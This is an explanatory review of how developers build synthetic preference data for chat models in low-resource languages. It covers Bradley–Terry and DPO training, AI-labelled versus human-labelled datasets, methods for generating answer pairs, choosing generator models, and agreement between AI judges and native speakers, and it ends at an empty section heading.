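# Synthetic preference data from strong language models in low-resource languages

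## What preference data is and why most languages lack it

Synthetic preference data are comparisons between two answers to the same prompt in which a language model wrote the answers, chose the better one, or did both. Developers use such comparisons in the last stage of training a chat model to steer it toward answers people like. In English, they can draw on large collections of human judgments. Most other languages have almost none, so a developer who wants a chat model in a language like Irish may use a strong commercial model in place of human speakers. How well this works depends on what the comparisons do during training and which resources the language lacks.

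### Making a chat model

Developers train a chat model in three stages. In pretraining, a network learns to predict each next piece of text in a very large body of it. The resulting model can continue almost any text but has no particular tendency to answer questions. Developers give it that tendency through instruction tuning, also known as supervised fine-tuning, in which they collect prompts with good answers and train the model to reproduce the answers. Finally, preference tuning trains the model on comparisons, in which people pick the better of two answers. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that this is often easier than getting an expert to write a good answer from scratch.

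This last stage uses preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt and two answers, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. In an example from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss." One reply begins "May the love and support of your faith bring you strength", and the other begins "Remember that healing takes time". The pair trains a model toward religious comfort if the first reply is marked as chosen, and toward secular comfort if the second is. Zhang and colleagues imagine two groups of users who would mark the pair in opposite ways, each accurately reporting its own preference.

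### What training does with a pair

A comparison carries no score, so training needs a rule that turns comparisons into numbers. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives every answer a hidden number, its reward, and makes the chance of winning a comparison depend only on the gap between two rewards:

P(a ≻ b | x) = exp(r(x, a)) / (exp(r(x, a)) + exp(r(x, b)))

Here x is the prompt, a and b are the two answers, ≻ means "beats", r(x, a) is the reward of answer a to prompt x, and exp is the exponential function. The right-hand side equals σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The probability that a beats b is 0.5 when their rewards are equal, 0.73 when a's reward is higher by 1, and 0.88 when it is higher by 2.

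A reward model is a language model with an extra output layer that produces this number. Developers train it by minimising −log σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), averaged over all pairs, where a is the chosen answer and b is the rejected one. The loss falls as the chosen answers score further above the rejected ones.

The formula gives each answer a single reward that applies to everyone. If six speakers in ten pick the religious reply to the grieving user, the best-fitting gap between the two replies' rewards is the natural logarithm of 0.6/0.4, or about 0.4. The gap would be the same if every speaker wavered and had a 60% chance of picking the religious reply. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, note that conventional methods assume uniform preferences in this way and often skew the model toward the majority.

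Once they have a reward model, developers can tune the chat model by reinforcement learning. The chat model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. Pushed too far, this drives the model away from the kind of text on which the scores are accurate, so the quantity to maximise includes a penalty for drifting:

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

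In this expression π is the model in training, and π(y | x) is the probability it gives to answer y. The reference model π₀ is normally the same model as it stood before preference tuning. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probabilities under π have moved from those under π₀, and β sets the price of moving. The best possible π has an exact form:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

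Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over every possible answer, which makes the probabilities sum to one. The tuned model takes the reference model's probability for an answer and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward. Suppose the reference model writes the secular reply nine times as often as the religious one, the religious reply's reward is 0.3 higher, and β is 0.1. The religious reply's probability relative to the secular one's is then multiplied by exp(3), about 20, which makes the religious reply a little over twice as likely. With β at 1, the factor is only 1.35, and the secular reply is still nearly seven times as likely. The tuned model therefore still favors the answers the reference model favored unless the difference in reward is large enough, relative to β, to reverse the order. An answer to which the reference model gives zero probability stays at zero whatever its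 reward.

Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, because it runs over every possible text. Rafailov and colleagues found a way around it. They solved the last formula for r and put the result into the Bradley–Terry model. Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. What remains is the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO), again averaged over the pairs:

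Loss = −log σ( β log(π(a | x)/π₀(a | x)) − β log(π(b | x)/π₀(b | x)) )

Each step of training on this loss raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with the largest changes on pairs the model currently ranks wrongly. DPO needs only a fixed file of pairs, with no separate reward model and no new answers during training, which makes it attractive to small teams. It also makes the file very important, because everything the student (the model being trained) learns about people's preferences at this stage comes from which two answers are in each pair and which one is marked as chosen.

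### From human labels to AI labels

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) estimate that reinforcement learning from human feedback typically takes tens of thousands of human labels. Their team at Anthropic replaced some of these with labels from a model. The team wrote about ten principles in plain language, had a model use them to criticise and revise its own answers to harmful prompts, and fine-tuned a model on the revisions. The fine-tuned model then produced two answers to each prompt, and a model picked the one that better fitted a principle. The team trained a reward model using only these AI labels for harmlessness and human labels for helpfulness. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to ones that had learned harmlessness from human labels. In a footnote relevant to other languages, the team wrote that it had chosen the principles in a fairly ad hoc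 way, and that it thought later versions should involve more stakeholders and vary with where the model would be used.

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) directly compared human and AI labels, which Constitutional AI had not done. It tested them on summaries and dialogue, with Google's PaLM 2 as the AI labeller. Because language models tend to favour an answer for its position, the researchers showed the labeller each pair in both orders and averaged the results. Human evaluators then compared the tuned models with a baseline that had only supervised fine-tuning. On summaries, they preferred the model trained with AI feedback to the baseline 71% of the time, and the one trained with human feedback 73% of the time. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 63% and 64%. Neither difference between AI and human feedback was statistically significant. On harmlessness, 88% of the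 answers from the model trained with AI feedback were harmless, compared with 76% for human feedback and 64% for the baseline. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) gathered 63,967 instructions and had four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, answer each one. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. This produced 340,025 pairs, nearly three times as many as the largest human-labelled set in the paper's comparison. A reward model trained on these scores alone predicted the human choice only 66.8% of the time, on average, across four human-labelled collections, though this was better than the open reward models of the time.

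All of this work was done in English. UltraFeedback contains only English samples, and Lee and colleagues took their dialogue data from an English-only Anthropic collection. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, explains that AI feedback replaces the probability that a human prefers one answer with the probability that an AI does, which leaves open how closely the two match and how the mismatch affects the trained model. Researchers could at least measure human preferences in English, but nobody has measured them for most languages.

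### What "low-resource" means

Researchers use "low-resource" so loosely that the label alone conveys little. In *ABAQUS*, Massoud and Ahmadi (2026) searched the ACL Anthology, a large archive of language-processing research, and found 4,789 papers whose titles or abstracts use this or a similar term. Together, the papers apply these terms to 1,073 languages, which range from a few hundred speakers to more than a billion.

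People use "low-resource" to describe different shortages. Some mean that linguists have barely described a language, others that its texts are not machine-readable, and others that its speakers lack a place in government and schooling. Nigatu, Tonja and colleagues (2024), in *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages*, sorted the definitions they found into four aspects: social and political constraints, human and digital resources, artifacts such as data and linguistic knowledge, and the say a community has in the technology for its language. The linguist Steven Bird, whose critique Massoud and Ahmadi recount, objects to the term itself. He prefers "local languages", because a name that mentions only what a language lacks reproduces the hierarchy it describes. *Structural Silence* (2026) makes the related argument that treating scarcity as a purely technical gap can hide the funding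 patterns, publication incentives and research priorities that produced it. If so, synthetic data may fill the gap without addressing its causes.

For preference tuning, it is useful to call a language low-resource if it has little usable text or labelled data for training models, however many speakers it has. Massoud and Ahmadi score 8,168 languages from 0 to 100 on corpora, models, benchmarks, grammars, dictionaries and parallel translations. About 74% score below 10, and more than half of those score zero. The index does not count preference comparisons, so a language can score fairly well and still have none. Irish is an official language of the European Union and had web text, a national corpus and earlier language models, but it had no preference pairs for DPO when McInerney, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *Qomhrá*, set out to build an Irish chat model. Indonesian has more than 200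 million speakers, but Wiyono, Anugraha and colleagues (2025), in *IndoPref*, found no preference set with prompts and judgments written by native speakers.

### The sets that exist

*CARE* (Guo, Naous and colleagues, 2025) found only a few public multilingual preference datasets that were neither translated from English nor rated by an AI. It named two, the volunteer project *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) and *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), for which Nvidia hired annotators for their fluency in particular languages. CARE adds native speakers' judgments on cultural questions, and IndoPref adds Indonesian. Two datasets from Meta, Community Alignment (Zhang and colleagues) and the one in *MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025), are larger or broader. Public voting sites such as Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare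 the answers of two models, are another source. *mR3* (2025) breaks down one release of Chatbot Arena votes by language.

| Set | Size | Languages | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant (Kilcher and colleagues) | 161,443 messages, with ranked replies | 35, mostly English and Spanish | More than 13,500 volunteers |
| HelpSteer3-Preference (Wang and colleagues) | 40,476 comparisons, 8,063 of them multilingual | 13 besides English | Annotators screened for fluency |
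| Community Alignment (Zhang and colleagues) | 233,319 comparisons | Several, from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India | Annotators in the five countries |
| MENLO (Whitehouse and colleagues) | 6,423 pairs | 47 language varieties | At least three native speakers per pair |
| CARE (Guo and colleagues) | About 31,700 rated answers to 3,490 questions | Arabic, Chinese, Japanese | Native speakers |
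| IndoPref (Wiyono and colleagues) | 4,099 pairs from 522 prompts | Indonesian | Two groups of native speakers |
| Chatbot Arena votes (*mR3*) | About 140,000 votes | 126, of which English is 52% | Visitors to the site |

Even in multilingual datasets, most languages have few comparisons. Chinese makes up 30% of the multilingual part of HelpSteer3-Preference, while Indonesian makes up 2%, or about 170 comparisons. None of the dataset's 13 languages is from Africa. MENLO divides its pairs evenly among language varieties, with about 137 for each. English, Polish, Russian and Chinese account for 74% of the Arena votes, and the other 122 languages average roughly 300 votes each. Even French had so little public data that the French government built its own voting platform, *compar:IA* (2026). Companies may hold more data in private, but a team working on a small language cannot train on it.

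In most of these datasets, people only chose which answer was better. Models wrote the answers in HelpSteer3-Preference, Community Alignment, MENLO and IndoPref, and many of those in CARE, so the pairs are partly synthetic even though the labels are human. OpenAssistant is an exception, since people submitted all but 8,576 of its messages.

### The price of a label

In a study of Norwegian, *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges*, Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2025) asked five native speakers to compare 300 pairs of answers each. This took each speaker roughly 15 to 20 hours, or 3 to 4 minutes per comparison. At this pace, labelling 10,000 pairs once each would take 500 to 670 hours. With three labels per pair, the minimum in MENLO, it would take 1,500 to 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work for one person. A set the size of UltraFeedback would take 17,000 to 23,000 hours even with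 one label per pair.

These numbers are rough. Samuel and colleagues picked prompts with long answers, which take longer to read, but they asked only which answer was more fluent. Checking local facts or weighing a moral question would take longer.

A funded university group can pay for five hundred hours of work, so money alone does not explain the gap for a language like Norwegian. Finding enough fluent speakers can be harder. In the 2022 Irish census, 40% of respondents said they could speak Irish, but only a tenth of those said they spoke it very well. McInerney and colleagues had one first-language speaker to check their data. AI labelling avoids this shortage, which is as much a part of its appeal as its price.

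### Measuring agreement

Whether a model can replace those speakers is partly a question of how often the two agree, and raw percentages mislead, because two annotators who flip coins will agree on half of all two-way choices. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases in which the two annotators agree, and pₑ is the share expected by chance, given how often each uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. In the Irish check, the speaker agreed with the model's own marking on 90 of 91 pairs, so pₒ is 0.989. With two equally common labels, pₑ is 0.5 and kappa is 0.489/0.5, or 0.978. These were easy choices, because the model had written one answer in each pair to be bad on purpose. Unbalanced labels can make kappa much lower for the same level of agreement. If both annotators pick the first answer 90%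 of the time, chance alone gives 82% agreement, and an observed 90% yields a kappa of only 0.44.

How ties are handled also affects how closely an AI judge appears to agree with people. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) compared an AI judge with one native speaker each of English, Korean and Chinese on about 100 pairs of answers per language. Kappa was between 0.63 and 0.66. Among the comparisons that neither side called a tie, the judge and the speaker picked the same winner 88 to 93% of the time.

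High agreement can also result from how researchers clean the data. Wang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.857 for their multilingual comparisons, weighted to penalise large disagreements more than small ones. Before computing it, they kept only the three annotations per sample that agreed most. They also dropped samples where even those three differed widely, reasoning that the task was too subjective or the annotators had missed something. This filtering is sensible for a coding question, but in the case of the grieving user it could remove disagreement that a developer would need to know about.

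### Three things a substitute must match

A native speaker may mark one answer as better because its wording is more natural, because it is more useful (correct, complete or to the point), or because it fits local values better. Local values are the priorities and norms that members of a community apply, including their disagreements with one another. A preference pair records only which answer was marked as better, not the reason, and the Bradley–Terry model turns that mark into one number.

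Some researchers have begun to ask annotators separately about the reasons for a preference. Wiyono and colleagues had annotators rate relevance and fluency before choosing a favourite. Whitehouse and colleagues collected separate scores for fluency, tone, "localized tone" (local expressions and cultural sensitivity) and "localized factuality" (correctness about the place in question). Fluency concerns natural language, while general tone and local facts mostly concern usefulness. Localized tone comes closest to values, but one of the MENLO prompts, for example, is about how to ask politely for a second helping at a family dinner. That is a matter of manners, and knowing the answer does not establish what a community thinks about faith, authority or the duties of children.

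A reply can do well on one of the three and badly on another. A stiff translation of the religious reply might suit a devout reader's values but sound foreign, while an idiomatic secular reply might sound natural but not appeal to the same reader. The three also need different evidence. A handful of native speakers can usually tell whether a sentence sounds right, but judging usefulness takes someone who can check the answer against the facts and the user's need. Values vary from person to person, so a handful of people is not enough to judge them. Wiyono and colleagues caution that their annotators came from a narrow demographic range and may not reflect the diversity of views among Indonesians.

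## How strong models write the prompts and the answer pairs

A strong model can supply any part of a preference pair, and developers use one in four main ways: they translate an English dataset, have several models answer and a judge choose, ask one model for both a good answer and a bad one, or have a model write from local texts. The methods differ in how the chosen answer is determined, which limits what a student model can learn from the pair. Some of the studies below produced instruction data (prompts with one answer each) instead of pairs, but they are relevant because developers get the prompts and candidate answers for pairs in the same ways.

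### Translating English pairs

The simplest method is to have a model translate an English prompt and its chosen and rejected answers, and to keep the original label. The translated pairs therefore reflect the judgments of whoever labelled the English ones. Okapi (2023) was an early project that used translated prompts. Lai, Nguyen and colleagues had ChatGPT translate English instructions into 26 languages and rank candidate answers.

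Translating a preference pair can make its label wrong. English raters may have preferred an answer because it was wittier, and if the translation loses the wit, the label no longer has a reason behind it. If the translator garbles a term in the chosen answer only, training on the pair rewards the error. The risk depends on the language. In *The Art of Asking*, Mora, Aryabumi and colleagues (2025) translated about 10,000 English user prompts into each of 12 languages spoken in Europe. Their translation model did very well in German, Spanish and Czech but much worse in Latvian, Basque and Welsh.

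Models sometimes write in the wrong language. *The Role of Synthetic Data in Multilingual, Multi-cultural AI Systems* (Chitale, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) introduces Updesh, a set of 9.5 million examples in 13 Indian languages. A model asked to translate English into Assamese often wrote Bengali, a related language that uses the same script. Automatic filters for the wrong language and heavy repetition removed an average of 17% of the translations from English across the 13 languages, but less than 2% of the examples in most other categories.

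Developers often check a translation by translating it back into English and comparing the result with the original, as Chitale and colleagues did for samples of 4,096 texts. A high similarity score means that the translation kept the content, but it may still read unnaturally, since even a stiff word-for-word translation can come back into English almost unchanged.

Even a perfect translation keeps the topics of the English set and the priorities of its raters. If those raters preferred a secular reply to a grieving user, the translated pair trains an Irish or Assamese model toward secular comfort. This hardly matters for arithmetic. Chitale and colleagues used translation for mathematics, puzzles and logic questions, arguing that reasoning depends little on language or culture, and looked for another source for the rest.

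### Ranking answers from several models

*TaP* (Jin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) used 65 models to answer each Chinese prompt, the largest with 236 billion parameters. UltraFeedback had used four models for each English prompt. Comparing every pair of answers would have taken 2,080 comparisons per prompt, so the team grouped the answers into five clusters by similarity and kept the most typical answer from each. The exception was the cluster containing GPT-4's answer, where they kept GPT-4's answer so that each prompt would have at least one good answer.

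GPT-4 then scored the two answers in each pair for relevance, correctness, clarity and completeness. It scored each pair twice, once in each order, and the answer with the higher average became the chosen answer. Five answers make ten possible pairs, and 27,715 prompts yielded 261,874 pairs.

Three doctoral students, all native Chinese speakers, checked the labels by comparing 300 pairs. Their agreement with one another was 77 to 80%, and their agreement with GPT-4 was 79%, 84% and 89%. Each student agreed with GPT-4 at least as often as with either of the other students. This is a good result for GPT-4, although three students interested in computer science are a narrow sample of Chinese speakers.

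Jin and colleagues also used DPO to tune five open models, each from two starting points, on their own pairs and on two existing Chinese sets. With GPT-4o as the grader, their pairs produced the best score on AlignBench, a Chinese test of chat models, in all ten cases. A set with human labels produced the worst. This doesn't show that AI labels are better than human ones, because the human-labelled set had about a fifteenth as many pairs and much shorter prompts. The grader also came from the same company as the model that wrote the prompts and chose the winners, and it may have favoured a familiar style.

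Ranking can only select from the answers the models wrote. Dozens of models write Chinese well, but a developer working in a small language may find only two or three that write it acceptably, and then the chosen answer is merely the least bad. The same limit applies to the values the answers express. If all five answers to the grieving user offer secular comfort, the chosen answer will be secular whatever the judge prefers, and scores for relevance, correctness, clarity and completeness would not show that anything was missing.

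### Writing a good answer and a bad one

Developers do not need a judge if they decide in advance which answer will be preferred. McInerney and colleagues did this for Irish while building their chat model, Qomhrá. Their method takes an English prompt with one good answer and produces an Irish prompt with two Irish versions of that answer, one good and one bad.

The team first had to find a model that could write Irish, and since no human comparison existed, they ran their own. They tested a flagship model and a cheaper one from each of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each model received Irish passages from Wikipedia and the records of the Irish parliament, and wrote a question and answer based on each passage. A native speaker and a learner each compared 120 pairs of outputs, without knowing which model had written which, and picked the output with the better grammar and the more coherent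 meaning. The three flagship models judged 600 pairs by majority vote. The team turned the choices into rankings with the Bradley–Terry model, this time giving a hidden score to each model instead of each answer.

| Rank | Native speaker | Learner | Three AI judges combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
| 2 | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 mini |
| 3 | GPT-5 | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
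| 4 | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4 |
| 5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| 6 | GPT-5 mini | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude 3.5 Haiku |

The AI judges ranked GPT-5 mini second, while the native speaker ranked it last. McInerney and colleagues suspect that all three AI judges were trained on a lot of text by GPT models and favoured what was familiar. On individual comparisons, the native speaker agreed with the AI judges, and with the learner, little more often than chance. The human rankings are also rough, because 120 comparisons across 15 possible match-ups leave only eight for each match-up.

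Both people ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro first, so the team used it to make the pairs. The team started with LIMA, a set of about 1,000 carefully chosen English prompts with good answers. For each one, they asked Gemini to translate the prompt into Irish and the answer into two Irish versions, one "natural, direct and fluent" and the other "unhelpful, not idiomatic, inaccurate, awkward". They also asked for a very high contrast in the quality of the Irish. The good version became the chosen answer and the bad version the rejected one, so the method needed no labelled Irish data.

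The native speaker then compared the two answers in 91 of these pairs, in shuffled order, and agreed with Gemini's labels on 90, which gives the kappa of 0.978 worked out earlier. The speaker would probably reverse about ten labels in the full set of 1,000 pairs, although one disagreement in 91 is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 6%, or about 60 pairs.

The experiment shows that Gemini can write bad Irish on request and that a native speaker notices. The same speaker had hardly agreed with the AI judges when both texts were serious attempts at good Irish. McInerney and colleagues attribute the difference to the level of contrast between the texts, and conclude that models can stand in for speakers only on simpler comparisons.

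The pairs also contain almost no information about values. Both answers translate the same English text, so they give the same advice as the LIMA answer, apart from any errors in the bad version. They differ mainly in the quality of the Irish and partly in usefulness, because the request also called for the bad version to be unhelpful and inaccurate. A student model could learn from these pairs to avoid broken Irish, but none of them compares two competent answers.

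The team trained no model on the pairs, so it is unknown whether a student model would learn even that much. The 2026 version of the paper describes the pairs as material for future training. It also notes that the native speaker speaks Ulster Irish, one of three main dialects, and that the evaluation did not cover cultural alignment.

McInerney and colleagues did train Qomhrá on other text from Gemini, an Irish translation of an English instruction set called Dolly. This tuning lowered the model's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale of 0 to 100, from 21.8 to 7.7 for English into Irish and from 22.3 to 11.7 for Irish into English. Tuning had at first seemed to improve translation, because the untuned model lost points for writing on after it had finished each translation. The drop appeared once the team cut off the surplus text. The model had learned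 to answer questions and stop, but its Irish had become much worse. This was instruction tuning, not preference tuning, but the result may also be relevant to the LIMA pairs, because Gemini translated those from English too.

### Generating from local texts

For the part of Updesh that required cultural knowledge, Chitale and colleagues gave Wikipedia pages written in the Indian languages to Qwen3-235B-A22B, a large open model. For questions that combine several facts, the model wrote a question about a page and answered it in a second step. For creative writing, it turned a page into a story and then wrote a prompt that could have led to that story. The team also gathered tens of thousands of entries from Wikipedia's categories on the culture of India and of its states and territories. These covered subjects such as festivals, food, architecture and religious practice, and the team used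 about 26,800 of them as starting points for questions.

This gives a developer prompts and answers on local subjects, written directly in the language. Each prompt has only one answer, so to make preference pairs the developer would still need a second answer and a way to choose the better one.

Native speakers rated 2,000 of the examples in Assamese, Gujarati, Hindi, Malayalam and Punjabi. They scored each example from 0 to 2 on several criteria, such as fluency and adherence to the instructions. Only 27 of the 10,000 scores were zeros, which is good evidence that gross failures were rare in these five languages. We can't tell from this count how many examples were good and how many were merely passable, because it doesn't separate the ones from the twos. The raters scored cultural relevance for only one type of task.

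GPT-4o rated the same examples and agreed closely with the speakers about toxic content, but this was easy because there was almost none. It agreed much less about whether the language was plausible and whether long dialogues were repetitive. As with Irish, the model was least reliable on the judgments that developers most need native speakers to make.

Chitale and colleagues then fine-tuned two models on Updesh and on three existing datasets. Updesh gave the best results on translation and summarisation, and its relative gains were largest in lower-resource languages. On multiple-choice tests, no dataset was consistently best. One reason may be that Updesh consists largely of long answers, so training on it resembles the writing tasks more than the multiple-choice ones.

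The method needs a reasonable amount of local text, and many languages have little or no Wikipedia text. It is also limited to what encyclopedias cover. A model can learn from an article how people in Kerala celebrate a harvest festival, but usually not which of two pieces of advice about a family quarrel they would prefer, and preference pairs record choices of that kind.

### Where the prompts come from

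A preference dataset covers only the topics its prompts raise, and a model asked for prompts without further guidance tends to produce many similar ones. Jin and colleagues therefore started from 724 of the 816 subjects in the Chinese government's catalogue of undergraduate programmes. GPT-4 listed types of question for each subject in three rounds, refined the descriptions, and wrote prompts for each type. It then checked that each prompt was complete, because models sometimes ask for a summary of an article without including the article. A further check was for prompts that no chat model could carry out, such as those requiring action in the physical world. The team reviewed 100 results of this check by hand and found 99 correct.

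The team left out only subjects from foreign languages and literatures, a discipline that includes many low-resource languages. They kept the top nine languages, along with linguistics, translation and business English. This makes sense for a Chinese chat model, but it shows how an ordinary decision about scope can remove small languages from the data.

A university catalogue covers what people study better than what they worry about. Prompts about engineering or law can make a model more useful, but questions about marriage, debt or a parent's funeral will appear only where an academic subject touches on them. Countries also differ in what their universities teach. For languages without a catalogue, Jin and colleagues suggest adapting one from a high-resource language, which would carry over another country's way of dividing up knowledge. They also suggest releasing a first model and building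 the list from what its users ask. That list would be closer to local needs, but it would reflect only the people willing to use a weak model.

Mora and colleagues translated English prompts and then rewrote them. Google's open model Gemma 3 27B first made each translated prompt sound more natural. In separate versions of the data, it then adapted the natural prompts to the local culture or made them more difficult. The paper gives the example of a question about Thanksgiving dishes. The more natural German version calls the holiday "Erntedankfest", the German harvest festival, and the answer changes from American dishes to bread, fruit, pumpkin and potatoes. The cultural version sets the question in Germany and replaces Thanksgiving with Christmas, which matters more there. The difficult version asks for a shopping list for the side dishes.

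Gemma also wrote the answers, which changed more than the prompts did. Making the prompts more natural altered them by about 24%, measured in single-character edits relative to length, while the answers differed by 64%. Some of the difference in the answers is noise, since a model can answer the same prompt differently each time.

The team trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each version of the data and had GPT-4.1 compare each model's answers with those of a model trained on plain translations.

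| Version of the prompts | Wins on difficult user prompts | Wins on creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| More natural | 57.7% | 63.8% |
| Natural and culturally adapted | 65.7% | 66.1% |
| Natural and more difficult | 61.8% | 64.6% |
| Half culturally adapted, half more difficult | 67.7% | 66.9% |

Changing what the prompts were about therefore helped more than improving their wording alone, at least on the difficult user prompts. On creative writing, better wording accounted for most of the gain. Cultural adaptation also raised accuracy on Global-MMLU, a multilingual knowledge test, by about 7 points on questions that depend on culture and 2 points on the rest.

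Results were less consistent in the languages with the fewest resources. In Basque and Welsh, models trained on the more natural prompts did worse at mathematics than models trained on plain translations. On creative writing, the mixed version beat the more natural one in Welsh and Latvian but not in Basque. Mora and colleagues could arrange human comparisons only in two high-resource languages, so the evidence on open-ended writing in Welsh, Basque and Latvian comes from an AI judge. They did not test languages in which the models have almost no ability, where they think the method would obviously fail.

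This kind of cultural adaptation also relies on the generator for what matters locally. Christmas is a safe choice for Germany, but the choices will be worse for a small community that the model has little training data about, and few outsiders would notice.

### Choosing a generator

All these methods depend on a model that writes the language well, and developers commonly pick the largest model or the one with the best test scores. In *Polyglot Teachers*, Miranda, Vulić and Korhonen (2026) tested whether this works by having ten models generate instruction data in Arabic, Czech, German, Indonesian, Japanese and Spanish. Each model wrote three sets of 10,500 examples per language, and the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter student model on each set.

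They scored each generator on its data and on its students. The score for the data averages four measures, each put on a common scale: the diversity of the prompts, the diversity of the answers, how predictable the answers are to the untrained student (a rough sign of fluency), and a rating by an AI judge. The score for the students averages the following quantity over tests of knowledge, chat and mathematics:

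gap recovered = (student − base) / (reference − base)

Here "base" is the student's test score before training, and "reference" is the same model's score after its developer's instruction tuning. A value of 1 means the synthetic data worked as well as the developer's data, and a negative value means it made the student worse. The researchers added the two scores and rescaled the total so that 0 is average.

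Gemma 3 27B came first with 0.73, just ahead of Aya Expanse 32B, a multilingual model from Cohere, with 0.71. Llama 3.1 70B, though much larger than either, came ninth with 0.14, behind a Gemma model with only 4 billion parameters. Neither size nor average score on multilingual tests significantly predicted how good a generator was. The study included only nine models of known size, so this result does not rule out an effect of size, but it shows that size is a poor way to choose a generator.

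Scores varied widely by language. Every generator did well in German, and all but one scored below zero in Arabic. Miranda and colleagues compared the six languages' scores with their shares of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers use for pretraining. The rank correlation was 0.886, meaning the two rankings differ only by two swapped pairs of neighbouring languages. The correlation with an older index of linguistic resources was weaker, at 0.37, and could easily be chance.

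The pattern comes from only six languages, none of them low-resource in the sense used here. If the pattern extends to low-resource languages, generators would write the worst data in the languages that need it most. Miranda and colleagues recommend that developers of truly low-resource languages combine synthetic data with targeted collection.

They also compared ways of generating the data. In German, having the model invent both prompt and answer from examples generally worked best. In Arabic and Indonesian, having it answer existing prompts or translate prompts from English was usually better. The best method also depended on the generating model. Answering existing Arabic prompts worked best for Gemma 3 27B and worst for Aya Expanse. A developer therefore has to run a small test before adopting a method that worked for another language or model.

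Miranda and colleagues ran such a test in Tagalog, which they had not used to develop the score. One of them, a native speaker, rated 50 examples from each of three generators on a scale of 1 to 5, without knowing which generator had written each example.

| Generator | Fluency | Cultural accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 2.80 | 2.74 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 2.48 | 3.32 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 4.10 | 4.22 |

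Aya Expanse wrote less fluent Tagalog than GPT-4o mini but was more culturally accurate about the Philippines, so a developer who checked only fluency would have ranked GPT-4o mini higher. Cultural accuracy, which meant correct references to local people, places, customs and norms, is closer to values than grammar is, but it is still mostly a matter of knowledge.

The choice of generator affected the trained model too. A small Gemma model tuned on 10,000 examples from GPT-4o mini scored 47.7 on FilBench, a test of Filipino language and culture. It scored 47.2 when tuned on public Tagalog data and 49.5 when tuned on data from Gemma 3 27B. Part of the gain with Gemma 3 27B may come from the generator and the trained model being from the same family, which also helped in most of the other experiments. These generators date from 2024 and 2025, and stronger ones now exist, so their rankings are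 less useful today than the method of comparing them.

Legal terms and cost narrow the choice further. Some commercial providers forbid customers to use a model's output to train competing models, and a team that plans to publish a chat model has to check whether that applies to it. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, avoid dependence on a provider's prices and on versions that may disappear, but they have their own licences. McInerney and colleagues built Qomhrá on Alibaba's Qwen3 partly because Meta restricted the use of its newest Llama models in the European Union. Price affects even well-funded teams. Jin and colleagues had GPT-4 judge only the answers to prompts that GPT-4 had written, because judging the rest would have cost too much.

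These constraints can conflict with quality. The Irish comparison included only closed commercial models, so it doesn't show how much worse an open generator would have been. McInerney and colleagues wanted Qomhrá to make the Irish-language community less dependent on such models, but they used one for both its instruction data and preference pairs.

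## How well a model's choices match those of native speakers

A person or a model has to choose the better answer in each pair, unless the developer decides in advance which answer will be the bad one. If a model chooses, the student learns the model's preferences, which are useful only as far as they match those of native speakers. In the Irish comparison, they hardly matched. Other studies have found much closer agreement, but mostly in larger languages or on simpler choices.

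### How a judge labels a pair

In direct scoring, the judge reads each answer separately and gives it a number, often from 1 to 5, and the answer with the higher score becomes the chosen one. Five answers form ten pairs, so the judge needs only five readings to score them all. However, a five-point scale produces many ties, and a tied pair has no label. In pairwise choice, the judge reads both answers together and picks one or declares a tie. The same ten pairs then take ten readings, or twenty if the judge sees each pair in both orders.

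Either format can use a rubric, a list of criteria that the judge applies one by one. The weights given to the criteria can change which answer wins. Suppose one answer gets 5 for correctness and 2 for natural wording, while the other gets 3 and 5. With equal weights the second answer wins by 8 to 7, but if correctness counts double, the first wins by 12 to 11. Whoever writes the rubric therefore partly determines which answer is chosen.

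Developers can also combine several judges into a panel, by majority vote or by averaging their scores. This cancels out errors only if the judges make different ones. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertising in chatbot answers, found that a panel of eight judges matched people less well than one small model, Qwen3-8B, that the researchers had trained on human preferences. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), which covers 42 judges and about 87,600 human labels in eight Indian languages, likewise argues that agreement among models does not mean they agree with people.

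### Position, length and self-preference bias

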